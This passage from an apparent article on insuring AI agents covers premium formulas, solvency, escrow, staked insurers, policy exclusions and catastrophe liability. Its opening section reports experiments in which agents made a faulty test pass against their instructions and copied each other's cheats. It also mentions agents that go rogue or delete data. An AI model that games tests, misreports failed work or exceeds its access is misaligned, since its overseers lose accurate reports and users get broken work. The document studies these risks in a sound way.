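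### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Of these, 16,129 ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

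When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

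Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, with no labels. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents held the share to 12%. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, against 2% for the rest. That comparison is weaker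 evidence of cause than the experiments with planted records, because neighbours influence each other. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated.

The experiments measured cheating on tests rather than insurance claims, and all the tasks were programming problems of one kind. The models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the results matter for anyone who sets a premium by testing one agent at a time. In large teams with an empty record, about 1% of agents cheated. At that rate, about two of the 191 unplanted agents in a network would cheat, but about 57 did in the networks with silent honest agents.

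Chen's gate might have a similar problem. When the gate refuses to let an agent delete data, the safe default is to log the proposed operation. Other agents that can read the log might learn the operation from it, much as agents did from the rejected cheats. Nobody seems to have tested this, but keeping refused actions out of shared records would be a simple precaution.

### Premiums that keep the insurer solvent

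In their simulations, Xu and colleagues counted an insurer as solvent if one period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs without capital or reinsurance. They compared their own premium, whose charge for bad outcomes grows with the loading $\lambda$, with a formula that is based on a proposed settlement standard for agents and gives a discount for collateral.

| Loading $\lambda$ | Solvent with the collateral discount | Solvent with the charge for bad outcomes |
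|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |

The higher premiums reduced participation. At a loading of 0.3, 14.8% of potential buyers took the cover with the charge for bad outcomes, compared with up to 57.4% for the discounted cover. Participation fell further as the loading rose.

The jump from 4.5% to 79.8% exaggerates the benefit of the charge, because the comparison was with the discounted formula, which charges too little. For the database migration, it charges about $3,732 against an expected loss of $6,453, and an insurer that charges less than its expected claims will fail with or without a shock. A fairer test removes the charge from Xu and colleagues' own formula and raises the ordinary loading instead. Solvency fell to a few per cent in that test, so the charge seems to matter.

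The simulation's 79.8% solvency rate can't be compared directly with the 99.5% standard in Solvency II, because the simulation leaves out the insurer's capital, which would raise the rate. It also leaves out late losses, which would lower the rate, by assuming that the insurer learns of every claim within the period.

In these simulations, common shocks mattered less than the choice of formula. This is consistent with the calculation for the pool, because when premiums are too low to cover ordinary claims, the insurer is already insolvent in most periods and a rare shock adds few failures. Once premiums are adequate, the shock becomes the main threat.

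### Monitoring, tests and limits

To address these problems, Xu and colleagues, who support agent insurance, propose updating the price during a task, so that it doubles if the estimated chance of loss doubles after a risky action. The contract would also require a new assessment when the provider makes a major change to the model. Such monitoring can quickly detect a change in an agent's behaviour, but it can't supply a loss rate for a new model.

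Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the agent as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of claims. They write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so estimates based on past claims will always lag behind. An insurer can test a new model before it causes any losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

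Suppose an insurer counts 20 test episodes as one real episode in the credibility formula. Then 10,000 tests on the new model count as 500 episodes, and $Z$ is back at one third on the first day. The number 20 is hard to justify, because the insurer would have to compare test results with later claims for several earlier models. It would therefore still need claims data, though perhaps less of it. The tests should also resemble the way the client uses its agents. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations.

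A cautious operator can also introduce a new model in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe research on self-driving vehicles in which each period of safe operation supports a claim about only a limited period ahead. In related work, evidence from before an update still counts afterwards if the assessor can justify believing that the update was an improvement. An operator might give an agent a small reserve budget at first and increase it as the new model's record grows, waiting before each increase until late losses have had time to appear.

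None of these measures removes the common shock, so insurers also need to limit payouts. If the policies in the earlier example paid at most 200 each in a shock, the standard deviation would fall from 98.5 to about 19 and the capital from 1,000 to 200 per policy. The clients would bear the other 800. Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. A client whose agents all run on one model would then have no cover for a defect in that model.

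Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, spreads the shock more widely. A faulty model update has little to do with hurricanes or earthquakes, so a reinsurer that covers all three can pool them. The obstacle is the size of the shock. In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, a provider has 10 million customers, and a shock with a 1% chance costs each of them $50,000 on average. The expected cost is $5 billion, but the shock would cost $500 billion if it happened.

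One advantage of agents over vans is that their operators can stop them within seconds. An insurer that saw the first few claims from a faulty update could ask every client on that model to set its reserve budget to zero. If a tenth of the damage had occurred by then, the shock would cost about 100 per policy instead of 1,000. This works only if the first losses are discovered while most of the damage is still avoidable, so it would help little with an error that stays hidden for months. It would also interrupt all these clients' work on the same day, and the contract would have to specify who pays for that.

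## Who pays for the loss, and losses no fund can cover

If an agent deletes a database table that a customer still needs, the customer may receive no money for the lost data, even if the loss is well within the reserve that Chen's gate deducted, because that reserve may be only a ledger entry.

Compensating the customer requires money that someone has set aside, a right for the customer to claim it, and someone to decide whether the claim is valid. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers three possible payers: the person or company behind the agent, an insurer, and the agent itself, using money locked up in advance. It recommends relying on the person or company at first and gradually shifting to the other two.

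Punishing whoever caused the loss does not compensate the victim either. Many blockchains require the participants who run them to deposit a *stake*, and *slash* it (take some or all of it) if they break the rules. *STAKESURE* (2024) points out that existing systems destroy the slashed money, and proposes paying it to the victims instead. Destroying the money may deter misconduct just as well, but it leaves the victims with the loss.

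### Escrow and cover for a single job

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a standard for holding and releasing money job by job. It separates the fee for the agent's work from the *principal*, the user's own money that the agent needs to do the job. In their running example, a user called Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. Andy and the agent's provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, a $2 fee, the deadline and what counts as success.
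2. Andy pays the fee into *escrow*, an account that neither side can draw on alone.
3. An underwriter assesses the job. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
4. If both accept, the provider receives the $10 and makes the exchange.
5. An evaluator checks the bank receipt against the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim the lost principal, up to the limit of the cover.

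If the agent loses all $10, the provider's collateral can cover $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. The premium therefore covers the average payout only if the agent fails in at most about 2.2% of such jobs.

If Andy declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can still go ahead if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk. Chen's gate would instead block an action that the budget could not cover.

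In their simulation, Hua and colleagues set the collateral $D$ and the premium $\Pi$ from the principal $M$ and the estimated chance of failure $\hat p$:

$$D=\sigma(\hat p)\,M,\qquad \Pi=(1+\lambda)\,\hat p\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat p)\big)\,M.$$

Here $\sigma$ rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the estimated risk grows, and $\lambda$ is a loading for costs and profit. With a principal of 1,000, no loading and one of the tested curves, a provider with a 10% chance of failure posts 269 and the user pays 73. At 30%, the amounts are 731 and 81, and at 50%, they are 953 and 24. The least reliable provider has the cheapest cover because its own collateral would cover nearly the whole loss.

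The simulation covered 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%:

| Underwriter's pricing | Users who chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk, no loading | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Correct risk, 100% loading | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |
| Every risk missed, no loading | 82.0% | About 91% | −67,483 |

Users did best in the last row because an underwriter that estimates every risk at zero charges nothing. Hua and colleagues conclude from the first row that a premium without a loading is too low to keep an underwriter solvent. But such a premium breaks even on average, so the deficit of 1,412 was bad luck. The loading matters because an underwriter without capital can't cover losses that exceed the average.

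The reductions in losses also leave out the premiums users paid. With correct pricing and no loading, premiums equal the underwriter's payouts on average, so users as a group gain only from the providers' collateral and from having fewer failures. In the simulation, failures fell by 12–23%, depending on the loading, because some providers refused to post collateral and some users then cancelled the job. The remaining providers were no more careful, since the simulation fixed their failure rates in advance.

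### Insurers that stake their own money

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) has an insurer post the stake. (This is Bangdao Chen, not the Chen who proposed the gate.) In return for a premium, the insurer locks up money on the agent's behalf and gets access to the agent's private logs. The agent may add a deposit that works like a deductible. A user who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond, and the insurer checks the logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can escalate the dispute to an outside verifier, and both sides then post a larger bond. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee, and the insurer's stake covers a valid claim.

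Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it, if

$$2L+B>F,\qquad S_I\ge L,\qquad S_A+V_{\text{future}}>G.$$

$L$ is the user's loss, $B$ the bond, $F$ the verifier's fee, $S_I$ the insurer's stake, $S_A$ the agent's deposit, $V_{\text{future}}$ the value of the agent's future business, and $G$ the agent's gain from cheating.

The first condition is meant to ensure that users pursue valid claims, but it counts the loss twice. The proof compares a payoff of $L+B-F$ for escalating with $-L$ for giving up, although the user has already suffered the loss in both cases. The condition should be $L+B>F$. With a loss of 100, a bond of 50 and a fee of 200, the published condition holds, yet the user would pay 200 to gain 150. This problem does not arise if only the loser pays the fee, as the protocol's rules require.

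The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. Suppose the bond is 200 and the fee 300. A user who escalates a false claim for 10,000 gains 10,200 if the verifier gets it wrong and loses 500 otherwise, so false claims are profitable on average once the verifier's error rate exceeds about 4.7%. Deterring larger false claims would require larger bonds, which would also discourage honest users who are short of money. The evidence may also be unreliable, because a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes.

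The third condition deters only deliberate cheating. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong table has not weighed its stake against a gain. The stake can still compensate the user for such a mistake, and it gives the insurer a reason to test the agent beforehand.

The second condition makes the promise to pay credible, but it is expensive. An insurer that backs 1,000 agents, each able to cause a loss of 1,000, must lock up 1 million if each agent has its own stake. Backing several agents with the same money would be cheaper, but *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) finds that shared collateral magnifies exposure much as borrowing does.

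### Policies that never mention AI

Most companies that deploy agents have ordinary business insurance rather than an escrow or a staked insurer. Much of that insurance may unintentionally cover an agent's mistakes. For example, a policy against bad professional advice might pay whether a person or an agent wrote the advice. Insurers call this *silent cover*, because the policy doesn't mention the risk and they don't charge for it.

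Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure can only be rough, since insurers don't record an exposure they never asked about. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

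Silent cover also leaves insurers and policyholders unsure what the policy means. If a firm's own agent uses a valid password to delete the firm's data, a cyber policy that covers unauthorised access may not pay, because the agent was authorised. If another company's agent breaks in during a test that goes wrong, the access is unauthorised, but no person meant to attack. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording after such break-ins. The industry has not settled whether an autonomous system fits the definition of an attacker or who is liable for what it does.

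The policy wording also has to define how to count losses, because deductibles and limits may apply to each one. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state directly what links several losses, such as one faulty dataset.

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from existing policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective from January 2026. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* describes AIG and W. R. Berkley as moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate insurance. Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a robust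 AI insurance market in the United States, on the view that insurance can speed up AI adoption.

Other insurers sell dedicated cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells such cover. It also has a safety standard for agents, AIUC-1, which Fortune (2025) describes as combining existing frameworks with safeguards that auditors can check. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) expects a single dedicated product to work less well than a mix of cyber, professional, product and AI policies with explicit rules for dividing a loss among them.

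### Why insurers exclude a risk

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an exclusion usually doesn't mean a risk is uninsurable. This market survey compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those 461, 52.7% were cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions.

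These percentages describe what insurers advertise, not what they would pay, and Leung and colleagues treat the share with cover as an upper limit. That share also depends on how broadly one reads the exclusions. The researchers counted the standard US exclusion against only three threats, but W. R. Berkley's broader one against 39. If the standard exclusion also applied to 39 threats, the share with cover would fall to about 49%. The count also gives every product equal weight, regardless of how much the insurer sells. Four products, including AIUC's, account for more than half of the cover.

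Even so, the survey shows that insurers exclude some threats from one policy and cover them in another. At least seven products covered *hallucination*, in which a model presents false information as fact. An insurer may exclude AI from a general liability policy even when the risk is insurable. It may have set the premium with other risks in mind, or it may be waiting for competitors to gather claims data first. It may also want to sell the cover separately, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance has predicted that companies will buy back the excluded cover.

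Leung and colleagues apply six tests of insurability, including whether losses are independent, whether they have an upper limit and whether buyers would pay the necessary premium. Hallucination passes all six, but the failure of a model that thousands of companies use does not pass the three named here. No product in the survey covers such a failure across many insurers' clients at once, so an exclusion for it is much better evidence of uninsurability than a general exclusion for AI.

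Such an exclusion is hard to enforce because, after a loss, a claims adjuster has to work out whether the underlying model or the client's software was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model without the client's software, which is possible only if the client kept detailed logs.

The availability of cover is also a poor guide to where losses occur. Leung and colleagues report that a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found none caused by *model drift*, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although seven products cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure a model's performance and base a contract on it.

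### A premium formula and its weak factors

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing dedicated cover:

$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{system}\times\text{sector}\times\text{accumulation}}{1-\text{profit margin}}.$$

The table works it through with invented numbers.

| Factor | Where the number comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
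| Severity | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, and attempts to make the system fail badly | 5,000 |
| Probability | Failures in simulated tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Exposure | Usage data from the model provider, or else a proxy such as revenue | 200,000 tasks |
| System | Judgement about design and safeguards | 0.8 |
| Sector | Judgement about where the agent works | 1.5 |
| Accumulation | Judgement about failures that hit many clients at once | 1.25 |
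| Profit margin | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The first three factors give an expected loss of 100,000. The next three raise it to 150,000, and the profit margin brings the premium to about 167,000. If each of the three judged factors could be wrong by 25% in either direction, the premium could range from about 70,000 to 326,000.

An insurer could directly measure only exposure, and only if the model provider shares its data. The probability is measured on simulated work. For severity, Trout and colleagues argue that *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can bound the worst losses, but the worst possible failure could be worse than any the testers find.

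The formula has no term for the insurer's running costs, so the margin has to cover them too. It also treats accumulation as a multiple of the expected loss, although the capital needed for a common shock depends mainly on the size of the shock. If the same faulty update would cost two clients equally, the one with smaller everyday losses may need a much higher multiple.

Trout and colleagues argue against waiting for claims data because valuable data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while agents go through a full cycle of development and use in about eight months. Past averages also hide differences between clients, since two agents built on the same model can have very different safeguards.

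The recent trend doesn't give insurers a stable base either. AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew so fast that the number of incidents still quadrupled. The largest losses also appear to be growing. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

This is a good argument against relying on claims alone, but it doesn't rule out actuarial pricing. Trout and colleagues themselves write that by the 1970s nuclear insurers had priced their risk with remarkable accuracy from very little data. But reactors changed slowly, and engineers understood how they fail.

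### When the loss exceeds what anyone can pay

A company can lose no more than it owns, and lawyers call it *judgment-proof* when it can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

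Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough. With $200 billion of cover, the premium has to be at least $200 million a year, and the safeguard would save $100 million of it. With $50 billion of cover, the safeguard would save only $25 million, less than it costs. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that, so in this example, private insurers would not offer enough cover for the savings to exceed the safeguard's cost.

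Money can't repair some harms. A fund can pay a patient whose medical records leaked, but it can't make the records private again. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy harm and defamation have no agreed monetary value. If a court awards 50,000 for a harm that the victim would have paid 500,000 to avoid, the insurer has a reason to prevent only a 50,000 loss. The victim may also be a third party who never agreed to the risk or the price.

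A catastrophe can also destroy the insurer's ability to pay. Insurers invest their premiums, and Trout and colleagues point out that a crash in AI-related shares would hurt even insurers that had sold no AI cover. An AI disaster could cause such a crash, so insurers' investments would lose value just as claims arrived. A formula may give such a risk an infinite price, and even a policy with a finite price won't cover the loss if the insurer fails along with its clients.

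### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for accidents and arranged the funding in layers. Each reactor site carries roughly $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute to a second layer of more than $10 billion. They pay only after the accident, so this layer depends on their still being solvent. If the losses exceed both layers, Congress decides what further help to provide.

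*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would cover events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be *strict*, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and *exclusive*, so only the developer would be liable. It would also be *limited* by a cap, and insurance would be compulsory.

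Trout argues that a liability cap need not encourage carelessness, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay, and a higher cap backed by insurance makes it pay more than it otherwise would. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, because safety spending probably responds little at that scale. He also expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to move fastest. A premium turns a distant, disputed cost into a definite bill they must pay in advance.

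Exclusive liability is harder to defend for agents. It reduces litigation and keeps premiums down, but it also relieves the operator of liability, even though the operator decides whether an agent can delete a database or move money. Trout argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That may be true of a model that escapes its operator's control, but an operator can still withhold a password or require a check before the agent acts.

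The parallel is weaker in other respects. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", whereas a radiation release is usually easier to identify. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which supports the parallel, concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic risk can seem less clear for AI than for nuclear energy. More than 90 US reactors share the second layer, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. If five of them shared a $10 billion pool equally, each would owe $2 billion just after a disaster that might have ruined them all.

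### Government as insurer of last resort

Some losses are too large for any private arrangement to cover in full. Investors could take on part of them through *catastrophe bonds*, which pay interest but lose their value if a defined event occurs. Earthquake bonds can use a measured magnitude as the trigger. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent trigger for AI, because a model's outage or withdrawal may have little to do with how much clients lose.

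*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure what private companies cannot, and charge developers fees based on their risk. Trout also considers an alternative from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller harms that are correlated with a catastrophe. If a $10 million accident showed that the developer had run a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the court might add $100 million. Trout objects that such warning accidents may be hard to find, and that courts and juries would have to estimate the correlation. He thinks government cover would cause less litigation and give developers a more reliable indication of which risks to reduce.

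He makes his case conditional on accurate pricing. But a government would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than a jury would, although it could employ specialists and inspect developers before an accident.

Trout would return the fees to the industry through *quadratic financing*, which matches contributions to research projects and favours those with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million to a safety project, it receives $(1+1+1+1)^2=16$ million, of which $12 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives only that $4 million. The method therefore rewards research that several developers find useful, but developers could also agree to back each other's projects just to recover their fees.

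Developers who expect a government rescue have less reason to buy insurance or spend money on safety, a problem known as *charity hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two conditions for it to arise in frontier AI: a disaster large enough to force an emergency response, and an industry that the government considers too important to let fail. Trout argues that the government is already the implicit insurer, so it may as well charge for the cover. That is a good reason to charge a fee, but one set too low would leave most of the subsidy in place and make it look legitimate.

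No government can compensate anyone for human extinction. A scheme can at most charge developers for risks that tend to accompany the risk of extinction, in the hope that developers will reduce both.

### Preventing losses or moving them

Anaesthesia offers the best evidence that insurers can prevent harm. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims records to find out what was going wrong. The records covered far more cases than any one hospital could collect. The findings led to recommended practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, though other medical advances presumably contributed.

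The evidence from cyber insurance is less clear. In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite, losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Researchers generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security much, partly because the prospect of an insured victim can encourage criminals.

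There is also a good theoretical case against relying on insurers. They can reduce their own losses by excluding a risk, which leaves someone else to bear the damage. Even when they cover the risk, they have a financial interest only in losses up to the policy limit. A safeguard that reduces a loss from $5 billion to $50 million saves nothing for an insurer whose limit is $50 million.

Insurance is therefore most likely to prevent losses when the insurer bears most of the damage, sees many similar cases and can insist on changes. Insurance for an agent that issues refunds could meet all three conditions. Insurance against a catastrophe fails the first two, because the damage far exceeds the policy limit and there are few or no earlier cases.

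Trout replies that catastrophe insurers would have to pool their money, so they wouldn't compete, and that strict safety advice wouldn't drive customers away because the cover would be compulsory. Insurers would then have good reason to fund research, inspect developers and lobby for tougher rules. The US nuclear industry's own safety institute once took warnings that had been ignored to a utility's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of two top executives.

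But the industry founded that institute only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactors had by then been insured under the Act for 22 years, and the prospect of insured losses had not been enough to prompt this step. Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. Much of what he hopes for comes from inspections and the power to demand changes, which a regulator can have without selling insurance.

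For ordinary losses, an operator can combine the two approaches. An insurer could require a gate as a condition of cover, check that the agent has no other route to the company's systems, and pay for losses from actions the gate allows. The budget would then limit what the agent can do, and the customer with the deleted table would have someone to claim from.
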